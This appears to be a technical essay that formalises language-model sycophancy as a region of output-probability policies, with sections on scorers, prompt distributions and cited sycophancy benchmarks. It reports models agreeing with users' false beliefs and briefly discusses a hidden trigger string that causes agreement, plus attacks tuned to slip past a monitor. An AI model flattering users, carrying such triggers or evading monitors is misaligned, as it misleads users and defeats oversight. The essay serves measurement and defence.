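# Defining a language model behaviour as a region in the space of conditional output distributions

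## What does it mean to say that a behaviour is a set of policies?

A large language model takes in a text, the prompt, and returns another text, the response. It assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random, so the same prompt can get different responses. This makes words such as "flattering" or "evasive" awkward to apply to a model. A model that flattered a user once might do so in half of all conversations or in one out of ten thousand, and a developer who wants to train the flattery away has to specify how much is too much.

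One exact way to define a behaviour is as the set of all models whose response probabilities meet a stated condition. An example is the behaviour "agrees with a user's false statement in at most 5% of responses". In class A prompts, users insist on the false statement, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and want no argument about it, while in class B prompts they ask neutrally whether it is true. The hypothetical model used as an example throughout agrees in 38% of its responses to A and 2% of its responses to B. Whether it belongs to the set depends on details that the condition doesn't specify, including how often users insist.

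### Prompts, responses and policies

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a "policy" is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, define a language model as a mapping π from prompts to distributions over responses, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Policy space is the set of all such mappings, including the many that no neural network implements.

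Suppose there are only two prompts, one insistent and one neutral, and only two possible responses, "you're right" and "that's false". The probabilities of the two responses to a prompt add up to 1, so two numbers describe a policy: p, the probability of agreeing with the insistent user, and q, the probability of agreeing with the neutral one. Every policy is then a point in a unit square, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. The policy that never agrees is in the bottom left corner, the one that always agrees is in the top right, and the one that agrees only when the user insists is in the bottom right. The four corners are the only deterministic policies. The example model is at (0.38, 0.02).

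Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, set up the same construction for any finite collection of prompts and responses. With n prompts and k responses, a policy has n(k − 1) free coordinates. That number is enormous for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Nobody can list all the coordinates, but the network can compute any one of them, token by token. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF and IIA* that the model gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and that the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The coordinates here are probabilities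 of responses, not of tokens, because whether a model agrees with someone depends on the whole response.

Some papers, such as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), treat "model" and "policy" as the same thing. This is harmless as long as the sampling settings stay fixed. The most familiar setting is the temperature, T. The network produces a score for each token, and the sampler gives each token a probability proportional to exp(score/T). Lowering T shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token, and in the limit as T approaches 0 the sampler always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

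The effect on a behaviour can be large. Suppose that the two toy responses are single tokens and that the example model's figures hold at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same network agrees with the insistent user in 27% of responses and with the neutral one in 0.04%. At temperature 2 the figures are 44% and 12.5%. Under greedy decoding it never agrees with anybody, because "that's false" has the higher score on both prompts. One set of weights therefore traces a curve through the square, and only the weights together with a temperature pick out a point on it. (With long responses the arithmetic is messier, since the temperature acts at every token, but the point still moves.)

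The system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before whatever the user types, belongs to the policy for a similar reason. An operator usually keeps it constant while users' prompts vary, and changing it changes the probabilities of the model's responses. For example, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts to shift one model along a scale from −3 to +3 for a given tendency and scores its responses at each setting. One could instead count the system prompt as part of x and leave it out of π, but would then have to specify how often each system prompt occurs.

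### Two ways of marking out a region

A region is a set of policies that serves as the definition of a behaviour. One way to define a region is to choose a threshold c and a behaviour measure m, which gives each policy a number for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The region is then {π : m(π) ≤ c}, or {π : m(π) ≥ c} when more of the behaviour is wanted. If the two toy prompts are equally common, the natural measure is the average agreement rate, m(π) = (p + q)/2. The region m(π) ≤ 0.05 is then a small triangle in the bottom left corner of the square, bounded by the straight line from (0.10, 0) to (0, 0.10). The example model has m(π) = 0.20 and lies well outside the triangle.

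The other way is to choose a reference model π_ref and include every policy within a distance r of it: {π : d(π, π_ref) ≤ r}. Suppose the reference model agrees in 3% of responses to the insistent prompt and 1% of responses to the neutral one, the distance d is the average of the two gaps in agreement rate, and the radius r is 0.05. The ball is then a diamond around (0.03, 0.01), with its left and lower tips cut off because agreement rates can't be negative. Other distances give other shapes and have their own difficulties. The ball overlaps the triangle without matching it. A policy at (0.13, 0.01) is in the ball, though its average agreement rate of 7% is above the 5% threshold. A policy at (0, 0.10) meets the threshold but is too far from the reference model to be in the ball. If the reference model never agrees in response to either prompt, the ball and the triangle coincide.

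A ball is formally another threshold region, since distance from a reference model is a function that gives each policy a number. In practice, a threshold on agreement requires the developer to supply a rule for which responses count as agreeing, while a ball requires a reference model that somebody already trusts. When there are more than two possible responses, a ball also restricts far more than agreement, because a policy can leave it by changing its wording, length or language without changing its agreement rate.

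Mohri and colleagues use both devices together. Their region is the set of "coherent" models, which give the same distribution of responses to prompts that mean the same thing. Within that region, they look for the model closest to the one they started from. If the insistent and neutral prompts counted as equivalent, the coherent policies in the toy case would be the diagonal of the square, where p = q. The diagonal runs from the policy that never agrees to the policy that always agrees, so a coherent model can still agree with every false claim.

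Convex regions are much easier to work with than others. A region is convex if, for any two policies π₁ and π₂ in it and any λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂ is also in it. In the square, this means the straight segment between any two members stays inside the region. One can sample from the mixture by tossing, for each prompt, a coin that lands heads with probability λ, and letting π₁ answer on heads and π₂ on tails. Averaging the weights of two networks is a different operation, and the result need not lie on the segment. The triangle, the diamond and the diagonal are all convex. The set of policies that agree at most 5% of the time on at least one of the two prompts is not convex, because it contains (0.04, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.04) but not their midpoint (0.47, 0.47). Constraints that are linear in the response probabilities always give convex regions, which is how Mohri and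 colleagues prove that their coherent set is convex. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex.

### Behaviour measures and Ryle's dispositions

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition of a behaviour measure, which is any function m: Π → ℝ from policies to numbers. A larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Rachum and colleagues work on explaining why trained agents act as they do, and existing methods could explain a single action, a single episode or a whole policy, but not a recurring pattern. They took the idea of measuring policies this way from evolutionary computation, where researchers had long described candidate policies by numerical features in order to search for varied ones.

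The function depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on their consequences. In the running example, m measures how often the model agrees with false statements, whether or not anyone comes to believe them. Rachum and colleagues measure sycophancy in language models, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the average probability of the response "You're right to push back" over a fixed set of prompts. A usable version has to count every way of agreeing, not just one phrase, but it has the same form. Rachum and colleagues set no threshold because they want to explain why m(π) is high, not to sort policies into those that have the behaviour and those that lack it. Defining the behaviour as a region adds a threshold that sorts policies in this way.

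The definition draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to call a glass brittle is to say that it would fly into fragments if something struck it, even if it never breaks. The word does not report anything happening to the glass. Similarly, a smoker need not be smoking now, but is "bound or likely to fill, light and draw on a pipe" in the right conditions. Rachum and colleagues draw four properties of behaviour from this. Behaviour is action-based, meaning that it consists of actions the agent tends to choose. It is recurring, so it shows up across many episodes. It is graded, since a policy can have it strongly, weakly or anywhere in between. It is also scoped, meaning that most situations have no bearing on it. For example, a model's replies to requests for recipes do not affect how far it agrees with false statements.

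Their music recommender shows why recurrence matters. The system chooses among millions of songs and does well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* by Europe for 10% of queries. Its operators would want to know why, but they would find nothing wrong with any one of those plays, because the song is a perfectly acceptable choice. The fault is only in the frequency, and it is easy to miss. Someone who tried 20 independent queries would have a 12% chance of never hearing the song. Ryle made the same point with a soldier who hits the bull's eye. One hit doesn't show whether he is a marksman or was lucky, and only further shots and other clues can settle it. In the running example, a single response that agrees with a false statement could also have come from a model inside the region, since the threshold permits up to one such response in twenty.

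Current work on language models also observes behaviour rather than relying on self-reports. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on 2,300 scenarios and recorded which of two courses of action their advice favoured, because a model's reports about its own dispositions may not carry over to what it does.

Ryle called dispositions such as brittleness and smoking single-track because they show themselves in nearly uniform ways, and he warned that philosophers went wrong when they took them as the standard case. He observed that Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a thousand different situations to convey her particular pride. Rachum and colleagues build on the single-track model and acknowledge its drawback. A measure of "overtaking" based on what a car does 20 metres behind another vehicle gives a misleadingly low value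 to a policy that pulls out at 10 metres. Sycophancy is surely closer to pride than to smoking, and the 5% region defines only one form of it, since a model can also flatter by praising weak work or by leaving out bad news.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also objects that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them. If "disposition" means an internal mechanism, that is correct, and a definition in policy space does not try to identify one. It treats two networks with different internals as the same point if they assign the same probabilities on every prompt. Ryle would have accepted this, since he denied that talk of dispositions refers to a hidden performance behind the visible one. But the objection still applies to anyone who infers a model's responses to all other prompts from its responses to a few hundred.

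### Who draws the boundary?

The 5% boundary doesn't correspond to any change in the square. A model that agrees in 4.9% of responses would be indistinguishable in ordinary use from one that agrees in 5.1%, yet only one of them has the behaviour. A graded property seems to have no natural boundary, so if a definition needs one, we have to choose it arbitrarily.

A further problem is that m can be any function, so any set of policies can be a region. Setting m to 0 for the set's members and 1 for all other policies, with a threshold of one half, makes the set a region. Policies that begin between 31% and 32% of their responses with the letter T therefore share a "behaviour" in exactly the same sense as policies that rarely agree with falsehoods. The definition allows m to have the four properties but doesn't require them, so even a function that assigns 7 to every policy satisfies it.

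Philosophers of dispositions have worked out a good reply to the question about the boundary. The simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Ryle among others, holds that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to obtain. Such a conditional is either true or false, so it doesn't capture the fact that a champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore proposed that a thing has the disposition if it would do M in some suitable proportion of the cases where C obtains, with context helping to fix the proportion. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, explains that things are first compared by how fragile they are and a threshold is then applied, so what counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile in a kitchen. For a language model behaviour, the measure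 m supplies the comparison and c is the threshold. A company might accept 5% from a general chatbot and insist on 0.1% from one that discusses drug doses, and it would be choosing these figures to suit each use rather than discovering where the behaviour really begins.

One difficulty with Manley and Wasserman's proposal, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody knows how to weigh infinitely many possible cases against one another so that "proportion" has a definite meaning. A region avoids this because whoever defines it also chooses a probability distribution over prompts, which makes the proportion an ordinary average. But two people who agree on the 5% can still mean different regions if they choose different distributions.

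Stipulation is a weaker answer to the charge that anything goes. It explains why the letter-T region is harmless, since nobody has a use for it, but it does not show that the measures people do use pick out anything stable. There is some evidence that they can. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) measured tendencies in six families of language models, pushing the models towards more or less of each tendency. They gave each task an "ideal band" within which a model's tendency should fall, so that too little could be as bad as too much. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. A measure that passes such a test is informative about behaviour beyond the prompts used to compute it. For the 5% region, the corresponding test would be whether models inside it also hold their ground in situations that its prompts leave out.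 A region that failed would still be well defined, but it could hardly be called the absence of sycophancy.

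## Which constraints on output probabilities can express a behaviour?

The 5% region limits how often a model does something undesirable, but some behaviours can't be defined that way. Suppose a model invents biographies and almost all of them are about men. No single biography is a bad response, so a limit on bad responses wouldn't rule this out. Or suppose a model praises a tax to users who support it and criticises the same tax to users who oppose it. Each answer may be defensible, and you can see the problem only by comparing them. Constraints on output probabilities can still express both behaviours, but they need different formulas and give regions of different shapes.

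### Limits on the probability of an event

An event is a set of responses, such as all the responses that agree with the user's false statement. A scorer decides which responses belong to it. Formally, a scorer is a function s(x, y) that equals 1 if response y to prompt x counts as an instance of the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that a policy π produces the event on prompt x is

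P_π(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) s(x, y),

which is the total probability of all the responses that count. The constraint is P_π(x) ≤ c for a single prompt, or the same limit on the average of P_π(x) over many prompts. For the example model, P_π(x) is 0.38 on insistent prompts and 0.02 on neutral ones. The constraint is linear in the response probabilities, so the region is convex.

Real models can far exceed a 5% limit. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated the user's opinion. Rates for individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

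A constraint with a limit of 0% or a floor of 100% is a special case because a single response can break it. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) calls such constraints "pointwise" and gives the example of a model whose every text must be about sports. A developer can meet a pointwise constraint by discarding failing responses and sampling again.

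### Targets for a proportion

Khalifa and colleagues contrast pointwise constraints with "distributional" ones, such as the requirement that half of the texts mention a female character. The formula has the same left-hand side as before, with an equals sign:

Σ_y π(y|x) s(x, y) = t.

Here s(x, y) is 1 if the text is about a woman, and t is 0.5. They tested this on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that they had trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. They raised the share to about 36% with their training method.

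A single biography can't satisfy or break the constraint that half the biographies a model writes for a prompt are about women. A filter that discards every biography of a man doesn't satisfy it either, because it raises the share of women to 100%. Greedy decoding also fails, because it makes the share on any one prompt either 0% or 100%. No deterministic policy is therefore in the region for "half women on this prompt", though some are in the region for "never agrees with a falsehood".

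An exact target of 50% also gives a region with no thickness, because a model at 49.9% is outside it. A usable definition needs a tolerance, such as 45% to 55%, which is two linear constraints and keeps the region convex. A developer can set targets for several proportions at once. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues asked for 40% of biographies to be about science, 40% about art, 10% about business and 10% about sports. Business and sports ended within two percentage points of their targets, but science rose from 1.5% to only about 20%.

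More recent models have the same kind of imbalance. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for children's stories. The lawyer was a woman in 18% of the stories that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer". They set parity as the target for each profession separately, so a model can't meet it by balancing male lawyers against female nurses. But 41% of American attorneys were women in 2024, so a developer who wanted stories to match the profession would choose a different target t and define a different behaviour.

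How they coded the responses also matters. They scored a story −1 for a male protagonist, 1 for a female one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and they required an average of 0. A model that left every protagonist's gender unclear would meet that target but fail a target of "half women", even though both could be described as parity.

Asking for the right proportion doesn't reliably work. Smith and colleagues first tried a prompt that requested male and female characters with equal probability, but a substantial imbalance remained. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that when a task calls for outputs that follow a particular distribution, models' actual probabilities are often far from it. Fine-tuning on artificial sampling tasks brought them closer in tests on 12 models, but sometimes made the models worse at arithmetic.

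### Limits on the change between paired prompts

The behaviour "the answer does not depend on the user's stated opinion" concerns two prompts at once. Its constraint is

D(π(·|x), π(·|x′)) ≤ ε for every listed pair (x, x′),

where x and x′ differ only in the opinion and D is some distance between distributions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used a constraint of this form for decisions about people, such as which credit card to advertise to whom. Their classifier gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The distributions for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people, which measures how far they differ in ways relevant to the decision. One of their choices for D was total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

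In the running example, the pair is an insistent and a neutral prompt about the same false statement. With only two possible responses, total variation is the absolute difference between the agreement rates p and q, which is 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36 for the example model. Limiting this difference to 5 percentage points gives the region |p − q| ≤ 0.05, a narrow band along the diagonal of the unit square.

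The band and the 5% triangle include quite different models. The band includes policies that agree with nearly every falsehood, such as (0.90, 0.88). A policy at (0.08, 0.01) averages 4.5%, so it is in the triangle, but its gap of 7 points puts it outside the band. *When Truth Is Overridden* gives a real example of a small gap with a high rate. Each model's sycophancy rate varied by at most 4.4% depending on whether users presented themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. Those models would meet a 5-point limit on dependence on claimed expertise while agreeing with most of the users' false beliefs. Dwork and colleagues point out that their constraint always has a trivial solution, which is to treat everybody identically. Similarly, a language model that returned the same sentence to every prompt would satisfy every paired-prompt constraint, so these constraints need to be combined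 with others.

An advantage of comparing a model's answers under different prompts is that nobody has to know the right answer. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models on moral disputes from Reddit, choices between two written answers, and contested yes-or-no questions. Each prompt was given with a phrase that nudged the model towards a given answer, such as "I think maybe it's A", and with one that nudged it away. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between how often the model gave the answer under the two nudges. Scores were mostly positive and rose with the user's expressed certainty. Using a difference instead of a ratio can reverse the ranking of two models, since a rise from 0.1% to 2% is larger than a rise from 50% to 90% by ratio but smaller by difference.

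The gap needs an absolute value because a model may give an answer less often when the user pushes for it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the contested questions, where its score was negative. Rachum and colleagues define a signed gap, π(a|o_P) − π(a|o_Q), the probability of action a in one situation minus its probability in another. The signed gap works well for explaining why a model favours one side, but if independence were defined as an upper limit on it, a model that routinely contradicts users would qualify.

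As Bhalla and Gligorić note, a model that changes its answer in response to new evidence is behaving rationally, so the two prompts in a pair must contain the same evidence. *BASIL* (2025) uses one prompt with no opinion, one with a third party's opinion and one with the user's own. Comparing the last two helps separate deference to the user from the effect of mentioning any opinion. *SyPS* (2026) writes eight versions of each situation, including a confident user, a hesitant one and one under emotional pressure. Eight versions make 28 pairs, and a developer could require a small gap on all of them.

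The constraint also depends on whether D compares full responses or only their scores. Dwork and colleagues observe that their constraint still holds after any later processing of the outputs. If the full response distributions on two prompts are within 5 points in total variation, the agreement rates are within 5 points under any scorer. The converse is false, because a model that always answers "No, although many people believe it" to insistent users and "No" to neutral ones has an agreement gap of 0 but a total variation of 1, the maximum. A limit on full responses would forbid this harmless change of wording, so for most behaviours it makes sense to score the responses first and compare the rates.

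Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, compare two contexts of another kind: a prompt, and the same prompt after an attacker has altered its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts tokens. They measure the distance between the model's next-token probabilities in the two contexts with the KL divergence, the expected log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities. (Between the example model's responses to insistent and neutral users, averaged over the responses to insistent users, it is 0.84 nats.) Their safety measure is the largest divergence that an attack of limited strength can cause without alerting a monitor, and they computed it for two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M.

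A limit on this measure is a paired-prompt constraint in which each prompt has many partners, and the worst partner determines whether the constraint is met. However, the limit doesn't quite define a region in policy space, because two networks that give identical probabilities on every prompt could get different values of the measure. Altered embeddings need not correspond to any text that a user could type, and the monitor depends on the network's internal attention weights.

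### Mixing policies that depend on the prompt

Paired-prompt constraints that limit a dependence behave differently from those that require one. Galozy (2026) proves this for reinforcement learning agents with memory in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*. A probe is a stretch of interaction that leaves something in the agent's memory. The agent then faces a fixed observation and chooses an action. In a conversation, the probe would be the earlier turns, in which the user insists or doesn't, and the fixed observation would be a closing question such as "So can you see it from the Moon?" A language model receives the whole conversation as its prompt, so two probes give two prompts.

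Galozy calls two policies ε-equivalent relative to a set of probes if their action distributions differ by at most ε after every probe in the set. The difference is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation and can't exceed 2. Policies that are ε-equivalent on these probes may differ on others. The policies ε-equivalent to a given policy form a ball around it rather than an equivalence class, because the relation isn't transitive. For example, if three policies agree with the user in 10%, 14% and 18% of responses after the only probe, and ε = 0.1, the 14% policy is ε-equivalent to both of the others, but they are not ε-equivalent to each other.

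To measure dependence within one policy, Galozy computes the same difference between the policy's responses after two probes and calls the result d(π). For the example model, d(π) = |0.38 − 0.02| + |0.62 − 0.98| = 0.72. A policy shows a dependence if d(π) > 0.

The example model, at (0.38, 0.02), can be mixed with a policy at (0.02, 0.38), which agrees mainly with users who ask neutrally. Each has a gap of 36 points. If the first policy answers three quarters of the time, the mixture is at (0.29, 0.11) and the gap is 18 points. If each answers half of the time, the mixture is at (0.20, 0.20) and there is no gap. Galozy proves the general case by taking any policy that shows a dependence, swapping its responses to the two probes to get a second policy, and mixing the two equally. The differences cancel, so the set of policies that show a dependence is not closed under mixing.

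Requiring the gap to be at most ε, unlike requiring it to be at least ε, defines a convex region. A mixture's difference between the two probes is the weighted average of the two policies' differences, and by the triangle inequality its size can't exceed the weighted average of their sizes. If two policies each have a gap of at most 5 points, every mixture of them does too. A minimum gap of ε instead gives two separate triangles, in the bottom right and top left corners of the square, and any segment from one to the other crosses the band between them, where the gap is less than ε.

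A mixture of policies can be in a convex region when none of its components are, which matters for testing. Suppose a provider randomly sends each request to one of two versions of its model, and the versions are the two policies above. An evaluator who tests the service from outside will find 20% agreement with both kinds of user and no sign that agreement depends on the kind of user, although both versions are far outside the band.

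Galozy's result is less of an obstacle for the dependences that developers want, because their direction is usually known. The set is not convex because "shows a dependence" doesn't specify a direction. But we want a model to agree more often with true statements than with false ones, and "at least 80 percentage points more often" is a linear constraint, which defines a convex region. The difficulty remains for vaguer requirements, such as that a model should take account of what it has learned earlier in a conversation.

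Galozy tested how losing a dependence affects return in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The reward was in one of two places, and the agent could take a detour that revealed which. A probing policy took the detour and used what it learned (d = 2), a shortcut policy always went to the same place (d = 0), and a policy formed by majority vote had d = 1. The shortcut policy earned a high return when the reward was in its chosen place 90% of the time. When Galozy reversed the odds without retraining, its return dropped sharply, while the probing policy's stayed stable. Mixtures of the two policies were robust to the reversal roughly in proportion to d. Because the shortcut policy had no dependence of its own, the experiment shows a dependence being diluted, not cancelled completely as in the proof.

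In a separate experiment, dependence weakened without any mixing. Agents first trained with two equally common hidden situations until d exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one of those situations in 98% of episodes. Over ten runs, d fell to an average of 1.37, while the return in the common situation stayed near its best, so someone watching only that return would have missed the change. Galozy tested small agents in artificial tasks, not language models.

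### How much of the definition is in the scorer?

With a real model, a scorer sorts every possible response into the toy case's two classes, "agrees" and "doesn't agree", so a policy is represented only by its agreement rate on each prompt. Each point in the square therefore represents a vast number of policies that differ in ways the scorer doesn't measure. The same policy would be at a different point under another scorer.

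Suppose a developer retrains the example model. On insistent prompts it now agrees outright in 4% of responses, agrees with hedges in 10% ("there's some truth in that") and avoids the question in 20%. On neutral prompts it avoids the question in 2%. In all other responses it corrects the error. If the two classes of prompts are equally common, its membership of the 5% region depends on what counts as agreeing:

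| What counts as agreeing | Insistent prompts | Neutral prompts | Average | In the 5% region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright agreement only | 4% | 0% | 2% | Yes |
| Hedged agreement as well | 14% | 0% | 7% | No |
| Avoiding the question as well | 34% | 2% | 18% | No |

The paired-prompt gap changes too, from 4 points to 14 and then 32. When a looser scorer counts everything a stricter one counts and more, its 5% region lies inside the stricter scorer's. Rachum and colleagues measure sycophancy with a single phrase, which is close to the strict extreme because a model could satisfy any limit on that phrase by flattering everyone in other words.

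Scorers in current use differ in what they count as well as in how strict they are. *FIGS* (2026) tells a language model judge to ignore warmth, empathy and helpfulness. A response counts only if it contains a sentence that the user could send or act on and that favours the user beyond what the conversation supports. Sympathy for someone who has quarrelled with a colleague doesn't count, but a draft email that blames the colleague on the user's word alone does. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a benchmark, ELEPHANT, that instead treats sycophancy as excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. A gushing reply with nothing to send or act on could count for ELEPHANT but not for *FIGS*, so neither region necessarily contains the other.

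*From Preference Data to Personalization* also labels each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that its grader can distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. The running example doesn't need these labels because every prompt concerns a false statement. On ordinary conversations, a scorer that counted all agreement would exclude models for agreeing with users who are right.

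Some scorers give a grade between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The same formula then gives an average grade, and models that behave quite differently can meet a limit of 0.05. One model might be fully sycophantic in one response out of twenty, with a grade of 1, and not at all in the rest, with a grade of 0. Another might be very slightly sycophantic in every response, with a grade of 0.05 each time.

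Even a scorer with an agreed purpose can leave the boundary unclear. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports agreement between its judges as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 for debates but only 0.36 for questions with false presuppositions, which are much closer to the running example. If two judges each flagged 20% of a model's responses, a kappa of 0.36 would mean that each passed about half of the responses the other flagged. Some of this disagreement may be measurement error, where a judge misapplies a clear rule. But where the rule itself is unclear, the judges are defining different events. They could report the same rate for this model, yet a model trained to satisfy one judge might still fail with the other.

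## How does the choice of prompts change what the behaviour is?

The scorer determines which responses count as agreement, but whether a model meets a limit of "5% of responses" also depends on the mix of prompts. The example model agrees in 38% of its responses to insistent prompts and 2% of its responses to neutral ones. Its average of 20%, which puts it outside the region, assumes that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If only one prompt in twenty is insistent, the same model agrees in 0.05 × 38% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.8% of responses and is inside the region.

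A definition of the region therefore has to include an input distribution μ, which gives each prompt x a probability μ(x). The behaviour measure is the average

m_μ(π) = Σ_x μ(x) P_π(x),

where P_π(x) is again the agreement rate on prompt x, and the region is {π : m_μ(π) ≤ 0.05}. (A limit can also apply to most prompts, or to each prompt separately, instead of to the average.) If w is the share of insistent prompts, the example model's average is 0.02 + 0.36w, which reaches 5% when w is 1/12, or about 8.3%.

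Changing w tilts the region's boundary in the unit square. With w = 0.5 the region is the familiar triangle in the corner, and with w = 0.05 its boundary runs from (1, 0) to (0, 0.053). The second region therefore includes a policy that agrees with every insistent user and never with a neutral one. It also excludes some policies in the first region, such as the one at (0, 0.08), which averages 4% when the two classes are equally common but 7.6% when insistent prompts are rare.

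Real models also respond differently to the two kinds of user. Bhalla and Gligorić cite controlled experiments by Dubois and colleagues (2026), in which models were substantially more sycophantic when the user's message wasn't a question, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person.

### Prompts with little or no weight

Two policies that differ only on prompts to which μ assigns probability zero have the same value of m_μ, so the region contains both or neither. If μ gave all its weight to neutral prompts, the region would be the strip q ≤ 0.05 across the whole width of the square, and a model in that strip would stay in the region however often it agreed with insistent users.

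A rare trigger is almost as easy to miss. Suppose a model agrees with any false statement whenever the prompt contains a particular string, and the string occurs in one prompt in a million. The trigger can add at most 0.0001 percentage points to the average, but over a billion prompts it would produce about a thousand agreements. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore looks at the prompts most likely to produce a behaviour, which often account for much of the risk in deployment. For example, the 99.99th percentile of P_π(x) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 10,000 prompts.

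### Where the prompts come from

According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), one of the two main difficulties in measuring rare behaviours is the need for an explicit and reproducible distribution over prompts. Evaluators usually take their prompts from logged traffic, a benchmark, a set of paired probes or a deliberately hard set. The criterion "agrees in at most 5% of responses" means something different for each of these sources.

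When the prompts come from logged traffic, the behaviour is what the model does in the conversations people have with a product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4.

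Even this covers only part of real use, because it leaves out business accounts, the programming interface and conversations with attachments, among other things. Traffic also changes over time. The typical variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. The definition of a region based on logged traffic therefore needs to include dates as well as a product name.

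Outsiders can't see these logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI traffic. The increase in error is surprisingly small for such old prompts, but it could easily change whether a model near the threshold falls inside the region.

A deliberately hard set instead measures how a model does on prompts where others have failed. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested this set on misbehaviours whose real frequency changed by at least half between releases. It predicted the direction of change in only 54% of cases, compared with 92% for simulated deployment on the same categories. Hard sets are still worth keeping because they may catch rare failures.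 A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. But a rate of 5% on a hard set is a different standard from 5% on traffic, and a model can improve on one while it gets worse on the other.

A behaviour defined by a benchmark is whatever the benchmark's prompts elicit, including responses to details that its designers never meant to test. The eight models that *FIGS* tested failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of its 390 sycophancy scenarios, so all of them would far exceed a 5% limit on those prompts. These rates don't measure how often the same models flatter people in ordinary use.

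Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, show how much wording can matter. They audited SycEval, a benchmark on which models had given in more often when the user objected before the model answered than after. At the two mildest levels of pressure, only the early objections named the answer the user preferred. Gupta and colleagues added late objections that also named an answer. Naming one raised the share of responses that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five model conditions.

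They also moved the instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 questions that two small models both answered correctly without pressure, this raised one model's rate of giving in by 19 points and lowered the other's by 7.8. Such a change could move one model into a region and another out of it, even though the questions and the arguments against the right answers stayed the same.

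Testing with paired prompts defines the behaviour as a change in the response between prompts, rather than as how often a response occurs. *SyPS* computes the share of its 28 pairs of framings in which one response is sycophantic and the other isn't. A model that is sycophantic under four of the eight framings scores 16/28, or 0.57, but one that is sycophantic under all eight scores 0, so *SyPS* reports the rate on the neutral framing separately. *SyPS* also chooses an input distribution by giving its eight framings equal weight. If real users seek reassurance far more often than they ask for an independent judgement, the score will misstate how often framing changes the answers they get.

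### How far can a result transfer?

The prompts a model receives also change after release. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies "natural prompt distribution shift", the gap between the prompts used in fine-tuning and those that users later send, and builds 192 settings with this shift from real prompts. Even if a model is in the region under one prompt distribution, its developer would want to know how bad its rate could be under another.

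There is a simple bound. Let μ be the old distribution and ν the new one, and suppose that no prompt is more than C times as likely under ν as under μ, so that ν(x) ≤ Cμ(x) for every x. Since P_π(x) is never negative,

m_ν(π) = Σ_x ν(x) P_π(x) ≤ Σ_x Cμ(x) P_π(x) = C m_μ(π).

The violation rate therefore rises by a factor of at most C. In the example, insistent prompts go from 5% of the total to 50%, a tenfold rise, while neutral prompts become rarer, so C = 10. Since the old rate is 3.8%, the new rate can be at most 38%, and it is actually 20%.

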